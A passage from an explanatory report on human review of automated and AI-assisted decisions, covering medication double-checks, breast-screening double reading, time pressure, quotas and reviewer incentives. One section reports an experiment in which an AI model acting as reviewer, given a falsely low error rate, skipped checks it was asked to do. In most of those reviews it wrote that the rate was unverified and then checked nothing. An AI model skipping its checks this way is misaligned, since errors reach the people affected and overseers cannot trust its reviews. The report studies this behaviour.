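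Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. They found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked as required. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

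The randomised evidence leans towards a benefit but has serious gaps. A 1992 trial on wards for older patients recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two people and 2.98 with one, across 129,234 doses. It relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. In a later simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a planted wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't have to. For a planted wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. But the pairs who had to double-check were giving insulin and the others a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of the rule.

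Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking does not work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, made this point in its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, which supports using such checks judiciously.

The evidence on what nurses actually do is much clearer. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

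| Type of check where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance would have looked excellent to a manager counting signatures, but the required double-checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with how serious the errors could have been. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check, but the interval is too wide to establish this, because it is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because it observed only 36 of them.

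Checks that nurses chose to make look more promising. Policy left double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the doses they checked (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). The checks may have helped because a nurse who asks for a second opinion when something seems wrong has a specific question for the colleague. But more careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations.

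Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The 1992 trial found a difference of 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, which would mean about 124 hours of checking for each recorded error avoided. The true figure could be far lower, because the trial missed many errors and studied different patients. Even so, the checks take a lot of nurses' time, and researchers have struggled to measure their benefit.

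Two people can check a step together and still miss an error in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred before the double-check and could have been caught, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. The nurses had discussed the incorrect step in 14 cases without recognising the mistake, and presumably never checked it in the other 15.

A 2026 review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, lists interruptions, the absence of a second nurse, heavy workloads, crowded wards and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip double-checks or do them less rigorously. Several of these are staffing problems that rewording the rule cannot fix. Priming a colleague is also easier than avoiding it, because people ordinarily ask for help by saying what they are holding. A hospital that wants independent checks has to make them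 the convenient option, for example by having the second nurse enter a calculated dose on a screen that does not show the first nurse's figure.

### Two readers in breast screening

Dual review is more formal in breast screening. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. European guidelines make no recommendation on whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision.

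Breast screening centres in England differ on whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion and showed only that the reader had entered one.

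When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's opinion and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Seeing the first opinion seems to have made second readers more likely to copy a decision to recall, but not a decision against recall.

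If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, it usually never reaches a third reader, because arbitration is mainly for disagreements. Among women whom the first reader wanted to recall, the readers disagreed in 33.0% of cases when the second reader could see the first's decision and 38.6% when they could not. If visibility caused the whole difference, about 2,200 of the 39,407 recalls that second readers could see would otherwise have been disagreements.

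The effect on patients was small. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader worked blind and 4.16% otherwise, or 200 fewer recalls per 100,000 women with blinding. There was no clear difference in cancers found. Part of the gap in recalls must have another cause, because first readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, and they made their decisions before the second readers did. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern among the six centres that used both arrangements.

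Blinding may matter more where no third reader settles disagreements. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and non-blinded reading 76%, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. An organisation with an arbiter can improve its checks by hiding the first decision from the second reader, which requires a software setting and no extra staff, but the arbiter should expect more disagreements to settle.

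### Letting AI decide who gets a second reader

Having two radiologists read every mammogram takes a lot of their time, and most mammograms are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

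About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, this means roughly 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction, which is consistent with the 44% the trial reported.

The main question was whether fewer second readings would lead to more missed cancers. Researchers measured this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

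| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the difference in detection was not quite statistically significant.

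Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the final result as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. This supports the claim that the AI-supported procedure is not much worse at avoiding missed cancers, but doesn't establish whether it is better.

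Roughly two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity does not depend on any fall in interval cancers, which are those found in the interval after screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, because screening found more cancers.

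Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms later, in which case finding them early could help, while others might never have caused any. Two years of follow-up is too short to settle the question. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity in the final analysis also rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring.

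MASAI's most important limitation for dual review is that it changed two things at once. Radiologists in the AI group had fewer second readers, but the program also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore doesn't show that second readers contribute nothing on low-risk examinations, because the program's marks may have made up for the loss of their contribution. A health service that adopted the risk scores without the marks would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

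AI can also add a check without removing a human one. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. It keeps all three judgments independent but does not reduce the number of readings radiologists do, so it is more useful to a service that needs better detection than to one with too few radiologists.

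### Choosing cases for a second review

A benefits office could apply the idea behind MASAI by having colleagues review only the claims most likely to contain an error. In the earlier example, 100 selected claims contained 30 of the AI system's 50 errors. A caseworker who detects 60% of errors misses 12 of the 30, and an equally good colleague who works independently catches about seven of those 12. These second reviews take just under 17 hours, or about 2.3 hours per additional error caught. When a colleague reviews all 1,000 claims, each additional error caught takes about 14 hours.

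The selected reviews are much more efficient, but they miss about five errors that a full second review would catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how those errors affect claimants. If all five are wrongful refusals, the office might add every refusal to the list, along with enough other claims that the colleague can't tell why each one was selected.

As with selected prompts, the saving depends on choosing the right cases. MASAI's researchers could follow the women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed, but a benefits office rarely gets such feedback. If the recommendation and the risk score both rely on the same misread payslip, a wrong refusal may get a low score and go to a single caseworker. The office can check for such errors by sending a random sample of low-scoring claims to a second caseworker who sees neither the score nor the first decision.

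## Time pressure

Every procedure described so far takes time. Under time pressure, staff can still tick the boxes, type a reason and sign as the second reviewer without doing the review that the record describes. The pressure may come from a deadline on one case, a quota across many cases, or an expectation that AI will save labour.

### Deadlines, quotas and expected savings

A deadline limits the time a reviewer can spend on a single case. A reviewer who doubts the AI's recommendation needs time to check whether the doubt is justified. If time runs out first, the recommendation may be the only finished answer, so the reviewer accepts it.

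Under a quota of 160 claims in an eight-hour day, each claim gets three minutes. A caseworker who spends 21 minutes on one suspicious claim has used up the time for six others and can only catch up by checking others less closely. Accepting an output is usually quicker than overriding it, so a quota discourages overrides even if nobody intends it to.

The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they couldn't supervise it properly because they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

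The third kind of pressure can exist without a written time limit. Organisations typically buy these systems to make decisions faster, as the EDPS points out, and may cut posts before anyone has measured how long a proper review takes. The remaining staff then have to work faster.

### The staffing sum

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and a caseworker without AI needs 15 minutes for each.

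| Arrangement | Minutes per claim | Hours per 1,000 claims | People needed for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 250 | 31 |
| AI with one ten-minute review | 10 | 167 | 21 |
| AI with two ten-minute reviews | 20 | 333 | 42 |
| AI with a one-minute review | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The system saves a third of the labour if each review takes ten minutes. Dual review requires more people than the office needed before it bought the system. Only the one-minute review saves as much as vendors are likely to promise. If the office has already committed to cutting hours by 80%, it has 50 hours left, or three minutes per claim, even if its rules require careful review.

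### When a check pays

A short review is sometimes reasonable. If a check takes *c* minutes, the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a missed error takes *L* minutes to put right, a check that catches every error saves time on average when *eL* is greater than *c*.

Lijo (2026) tested a version of this rule in *Counting the Bandages*. A reviewer checked nine figures in a short financial brief, at an assumed three minutes per figure, or 27 minutes in total. A missed error wasted 600 minutes. Checking every figure therefore saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error.

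The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both costs were numbers in its prompt. When the prompt included the true error rate, the model mostly followed the arithmetic. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and checked every figure in all reviews at 10% or more. This is evidence about how a model follows instructions, so it doesn't show how caseworkers decide what to check.

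Lijo also told the model that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The model then checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Under the assumed time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

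People miss errors even when they check, and they also overturn correct outputs. With a detection rate of *d* and a false override rate of *f*, and assuming that a false override costs as much as a missed error, review pays when

*L* × [*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *c*.

In the running example, the reviewer catches 60% of errors but overturns 5% of correct recommendations, so the expression in brackets is negative and review is never worthwhile. For the more selective reviewer, who overturns only 1% of correct recommendations, a ten-minute review is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong decision saves more than about eight hours.

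The rule also depends on whether the office counts claimants' losses as well as its own staff time. If one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals and each appeal takes three hours of staff time, a wrongful refusal takes up an average of 36 minutes. At a 5% error rate, the office would then have reason to spend less than two minutes on each check. A family that loses its rent money would consider its own loss much greater than 36 minutes of staff time.

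The remaining question is how long a check should last. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*). Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate, and *k* is the average time it takes to find an error. If ten minutes is enough to find 60% of errors, *k* is about 11 minutes. The formula then gives these results for the office's 50 errors:

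| Minutes per claim | Hours per 1,000 claims | Errors caught | Hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 83 | 18 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 167 | 30 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 333 | 42 | 13.9 |

Cutting the review from ten minutes to one saves 150 hours and lets through about 26 more errors. If each missed error wastes ten hours and false overrides are negligible, the best review length is about 11 minutes. If each wastes less than about 3.8 hours, even the first minute of review isn't worthwhile. Real checks may follow a different curve. A caseworker who needs three minutes to open the documents will catch almost nothing in one minute, while some errors may be obvious at a glance.

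In Lijo's model, a reviewer who always checks for the best length of time will check less as the AI improves, so the share of all cases that end in a wrong decision stays the same. With the figures above, about 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 would remain whether the AI was wrong in 20% of cases or 5%. The better AI would save time, but it would reduce wrong decisions only once it was accurate enough for the office to stop checking.

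### Experiments with deadlines

The best-known experiments on deadlines used simple prediction systems and puzzles, and predate current AI models. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The workers saw an AI prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction to see whether the workers would notice.

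People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore seems to have helped people reject bad advice without making them more suspicious in general. But the estimate is imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the trend runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the observed effect.

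*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that supports the main result and adds an important qualification. The 316 participants worked on logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Half saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI's advice averaged 70% accuracy, with half marks for an acceptable medicine that was not the best one.

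| Outcome | Without timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, AI's answer first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Followed poor advice, AI's answer first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed poor advice, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, AI's answer first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

The timer made people who saw the AI's answer first much more likely to follow poor advice. But their accuracy fell by only about 3 points, compared with 15 for people working alone. A tight deadline is therefore a reason both to worry about automation bias and to want AI assistance. Under the timer, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and relied less on poor advice, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

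In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. When the AI's answer came first, reliance on poor advice was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had worked under the timer kept up their faster pace when it disappeared. If caseworkers do the same, lifting a quota may not restore careful review straight away.

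The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for their final decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the study, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to revise their answer. With little time to reconsider, people tend to keep their first answer. A judgment-first procedure with a rushed second stage could therefore make caseworkers reject more good advice.

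Newer work with professionals is consistent with time pressure being harmful, but the results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the 28 pathology experts made half of their estimates under a time limit. They abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger, in line with the stronger anchoring described earlier. Time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and AI support reduced this loss, as in the puzzle experiment.

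Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls it "robust", while *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings as mixed and cites a study in which people relied less on automation when time was short. *Offloading Score* compares programmers who had one hour for a task with others who had four, to validate a new measure of reliance. The validation assumes that the shorter limit increases reliance, so the comparison can't serve as independent proof that it does. The experiments fit the mixed reading better, since the effect depends on when people see the advice and which stage is rushed.

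### When AI makes checking faster

AI assistance can also relieve time pressure by making the check quicker. Los Angeles County's main trial court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or up to 2,000 hours a year. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained research assistants needed an average of 14.1 minutes per case, a pace that would require about 7,000 hours a year. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment.

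In the study's experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant, completing 204 case reviews in each group. On average, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each legal requirement and took 12.8 seconds (26%) less to check it. This implies that reviewing all seven requirements took about 4.3 minutes with the assistant and 5.8 without.

The assistant quoted the relevant passage for each recommendation and highlighted it in the original document. It saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. In Lijo's formula, it reduced *k*, the time needed to find an error. A lower *k* can reduce both errors and working time, whereas shortening the review saves time but lets more errors through.

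The evidence that the assistant helped students catch serious errors is weaker. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment, and students rejected eight without the assistant and nine with it. The assistant helped more clearly with requests for too much money. Students rejected 94% of the 18 defective requests with it and 61% without it. Students using the assistant also followed some of its mistakes that unassisted reviewers avoided.

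The students had up to ten minutes per case and usually finished well before that, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the court's pace of four minutes. If time ran out, the software marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied. An organisation should be wary of copying this default, which in a real court would favour the creditor.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared diagnoses with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment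 and so did not deny anyone care.

Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, or full-time work for about 150 doctors over the two months. An insurer could reasonably argue that a dispute over a cheap test isn't worth ten minutes of a doctor's time. That would justify openly automating the decision and making it easy to appeal, but it wouldn't justify attaching a doctor's name to a review that nobody had time to do.

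Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to continue. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician competent to assess the case, not an AI tool, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such refusals personally.

These laws make a batch signature harder to defend because they require a clinician to consider the individual patient. But they do not set a minimum review time or limit how many cases a clinician can review in a day. An insurer could therefore employ qualified reviewers and still give them too little time, as a deployer could under Article 26 of the AI Act.

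### Protecting time for review

The most direct remedy is a minimum review time. Suppose ten caseworkers receive 600 claims a day and spend eight minutes on each, which fills their working day. A ten-minute minimum cuts their capacity to 480 claims, so the backlog grows by 120 a day. After 20 working days, 2,400 claims are waiting and each new claimant waits an extra five days. By the search formula, caseworkers catch between two and three more errors in every 600 claims with the two extra minutes. Hiring three more caseworkers would avoid the delay.

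A minimum time also wastes time on simple claims, and a caseworker can wait it out without reading anything. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people had to stay on each case until the time ran out, but only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it. A minimum is more useful for flagging rushed decisions. An office that investigates any refusal approved in under a minute will find refusals signed in batches without slowing down everyone else.

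A cap on caseload protects the same total time but lets the reviewer divide it among claims. With a cap of 48 claims a day, a caseworker could spend three minutes on a simple claim and half an hour on a complicated one. This suits benefit claims better than a fixed minimum because they vary widely. But the cap creates the same backlog as the ten-minute minimum unless the office hires more people, and claimants who need money for rent may prefer a quicker decision with a slightly higher risk of error.

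The office could instead give a full review only to risky cases. In the earlier example, 100 selected claims contained 30 of the AI's 50 errors. Ten minutes on each of those claims and one minute on each of the other 900 takes about 32 hours and catches about 20 errors. Spreading the same 32 hours evenly over all 1,000 claims would catch only about eight. Most claimants would also get a faster decision, but those in the selected group would wait longer. If the office mostly selects people with irregular income or foreign documents, the same people will be delayed repeatedly.

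A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, gives reason not to expect too much from this approach. They gave people 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. Overall accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% when every case got the same time. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with 25 seconds were right only 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people without AI. Telling people that the AI had low confidence raised accuracy on these cases to 43.8%. An office that selects claims for full review should therefore tell the caseworker why a claim needs attention, and could withhold the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has judged the claim.

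A right to delay lets the reviewer postpone a decision when there isn't enough time to resolve a specific doubt, without the postponement counting against a quota. If caseworkers postpone 5% of 600 claims for three days, 30 people wait a total of 90 days. If a backlog delays all 600 claims by five days, the total is 3,000 days. Postponing only the claims that need it therefore causes much less waiting, but delay can still do serious harm, as it did to the patients who went without a needed drug after a hard stop.

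The office can reduce that harm by making a provisional payment while it checks a doubtful refusal, and by setting a deadline for the decision. It also needs enough spare staff time for postponed claims, or caseworkers will face them at the end of the week with the same quota and less time. Where a decision can't wait, as in an emergency department, the organisation can let one person take a step that someone else can later reverse, and schedule the full review for afterwards.

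## Incentives

A caseworker with plenty of time may still accept a recommendation they doubt, because a mistake made by overriding the system can be worse for them than one made by following it. Their choice depends partly on which mistakes are discovered and who is blamed for them.

### Four outcomes for the reviewer

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker accepts | The claim closes and nobody asks about it | The claimant suffers, and the caseworker can point to the system |
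| Caseworker overrides | The mistake belongs to the caseworker alone | The decision is right, but usually nobody notices |

Suppose a failed acceptance harms the caseworker by *A* and a failed override harms them by *B*. If they think there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong, accepting has an expected cost of *pA* and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Overriding is the better choice for them only when

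*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

The earlier formula for the effort of writing reasons assumed that a failed override and a failed acceptance are equally bad for the caseworker. Without that effort, the caseworker would override whenever the system seemed more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the office blames caseworkers four times as much for a failed override as for a failed acceptance, this threshold rises to 80%. If it blames the system for every failed acceptance, the caseworker's penalty for one, *A*, is zero, and the caseworker will override only when certain that the system is wrong. Rewarding correct overrides would help, but in the four-to-one case the reward would have to be three times *A* to bring the threshold back to 50%.

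Also, a caseworker can be blamed for a mistake only if someone discovers it. Suppose auditors find 30% of wrong payments, while 10% of wrongly refused claimants appeal. The table shows how sure the caseworker would have to be that the AI is wrong before overriding it.

| Situation | AI recommends refusal | AI recommends payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally visible and equally blamed | 50% | 50% |
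| Failed overrides blamed four times as much | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong payments three times as likely to come to light | 75% | 25% |
| Both of these | 92% | 57% |

Caseworkers who are blamed more for mistakes when they overrule the AI than when they follow it have a reason to defer to it. If wrongful approvals are also more likely to be discovered than wrongful refusals, caseworkers have a reason to refuse claims whatever the AI recommends. Both incentives favour refusal when the AI recommends it, so wrongful refusals recommended by the AI are the errors this office is least likely to correct.

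### A model of reluctance to deviate

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop this idea into a formal model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge who can jail a defendant (the safe option) or release them (the risky one). Jailing someone who would have behaved well incurs a loss of *c*₁, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court incurs a loss of *c*₂. A judge who wants to minimise expected loss releases the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

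The model adds a personal loss, Δ, which the judge suffers only after releasing someone against the algorithm's advice and turning out to be wrong. When the algorithm recommends jail, the threshold for release falls to

*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 3, the judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If Δ is 4, the judge releases only people with a risk of up to 12.5%. A defendant whose risk is 20% even after the judge has taken the recommendation into account therefore goes to jail, although release would have a lower expected cost to society (0.6 compared with 0.8).

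McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ increases, people follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions on average. Anything the judge learned from the defendant's answers in court then no longer affects the decision. In some settings, people make worse decisions with any recommendation than with none.

The damage need not be that large. In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each have one equally useful piece of information, and the outcome depends on the two together. With the same costs as above, the example gives these results:

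| Situation | Average loss per case |
|---|---|
| Judge without a recommendation | 0.375 |
| Judge with a recommendation and no fear of deviating | 0.188 |
| Judge with a recommendation and a Δ of 4 | 0.195 |
| Judge who never releases against a recommendation to jail | 0.219 |

Even extreme fear cancels only a sixth of the recommendation's benefit here. The fact that staff defer to a good system doesn't show that their office would be better off without the system.

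One source of Δ is institutional. A hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm approved it, and a doctor who overrides a recommendation may face more scrutiny if the patient is harmed. Another is psychological, because people may treat the recommendation as a starting point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. If the judge weighs such losses twice as heavily as gains, Δ equals *c*₂ and the threshold is about 14%, even if nobody blames the judge. Treating overrides more fairly would not remove this second source.

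McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also propose changing the advice. The algorithm could recommend the safe option less often, or give no recommendation in borderline cases. A benefits office could, for example, have its system withhold recommendations on claims that score close to the line between granting and refusing. The caseworker would lose some information but would have no recommendation to deviate from.

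These results are theoretical and assume that the reviewer otherwise wants the same thing as the organisation. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the reviewer's priorities differ from the organisation's, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve decisions. This could apply to the many bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study whose overrides did worse than the algorithm.

### Blame for failures the reviewer couldn't prevent

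Sometimes the person gets the blame even for following the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She argues that people often hold the nearest human operator responsible for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

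A caseworker can be disciplined for an AI error they had little time to catch. This can happen if an AI summary misreads a payslip, the quota allows one minute per claim, and the agency disciplines whoever signed the refusal. Green warned of the same danger in his criticism of oversight policies.

Blaming people for accepting incorrect AI recommendations may not make them check if the penalty is too small. Suppose a wrong decision would harm the caseworker as much as 200 minutes of extra work. In the running example, a ten-minute check catches 60% of the AI's errors, which lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 2% if false overrides are negligible. The check reduces the caseworker's expected harm by the equivalent of six minutes of work, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. If the penalty doubles, the reduction is 12 minutes and the check becomes worthwhile.

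Under a one-minute quota, the caseworker cannot lower the chance of error below about 4.6%, however severe the penalty. Beyond that point, more liability mainly affects which kind of mistake they would rather make. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and that nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A caseworker can similarly limit the risk of blame by refusing doubtful claims or passing them to someone else.

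The closest evidence comes from the accountability experiments described earlier, in which being answerable for accuracy reduced errors among students but not among airline pilots. None of the participants risked damages or dismissal. Individual liability is easiest to defend when a reviewer had the time and information to catch an error but didn't use them, for example by signing refusals without opening the files. If the organisation withheld either, it should be liable instead, because it can provide both.

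### What hiring and lending professionals did

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after it had tripled in value.

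The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system on the applicants' results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" version left both out. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

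Participants followed the fair and generic versions of the AI to a similar, limited extent. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected who got the job or loan. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair version removed this gap, and the generic version reversed it. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices, by about the same amount with or without AI.

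The professionals in the experiment earned more if the person they chose performed well or repaid more. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that most would have earned significantly more by always following either version of the AI. Since they didn't, the paper describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The pay averaged only about €4 to €6, so a larger reward might have had more effect.

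None of the participants had a manager who would blame them for a failed override, which may explain why they deferred to the AI less than predicted. The result is consistent with fear of blame causing much of the deference in real offices, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary blame. The experiment also shows a risk in making overrides easy, since some participants used them to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

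In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and were reluctant to question company policy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research in which people who followed a biased algorithm didn't necessarily feel guilty, perhaps because they thought whoever had told them to use it was responsible.

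The finding about employers' interests is much weaker than the experimental results because it comes from 13 volunteers. The report also describes them inconsistently, with one table listing four Germans, all in human resources, and another listing five, all in banking. The researchers had no separate data for testing the AI systems, so the systems' accuracy may be overstated. In the fair version, other inputs, such as income, could still partly stand in for gender. The experiment also excluded hundreds of recruits who failed questions about the instructions.

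### Robodebt

If reviewers put their employer first, the employer's incentives matter. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared their annual income in tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other records, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment on that basis.

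Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Averaging their annual income would show them earning A$1,000 in every fortnight they were on benefits. The calculation was simple arithmetic, not AI. Staff who had previously investigated such mismatches would often have seen the problem from a payslip.

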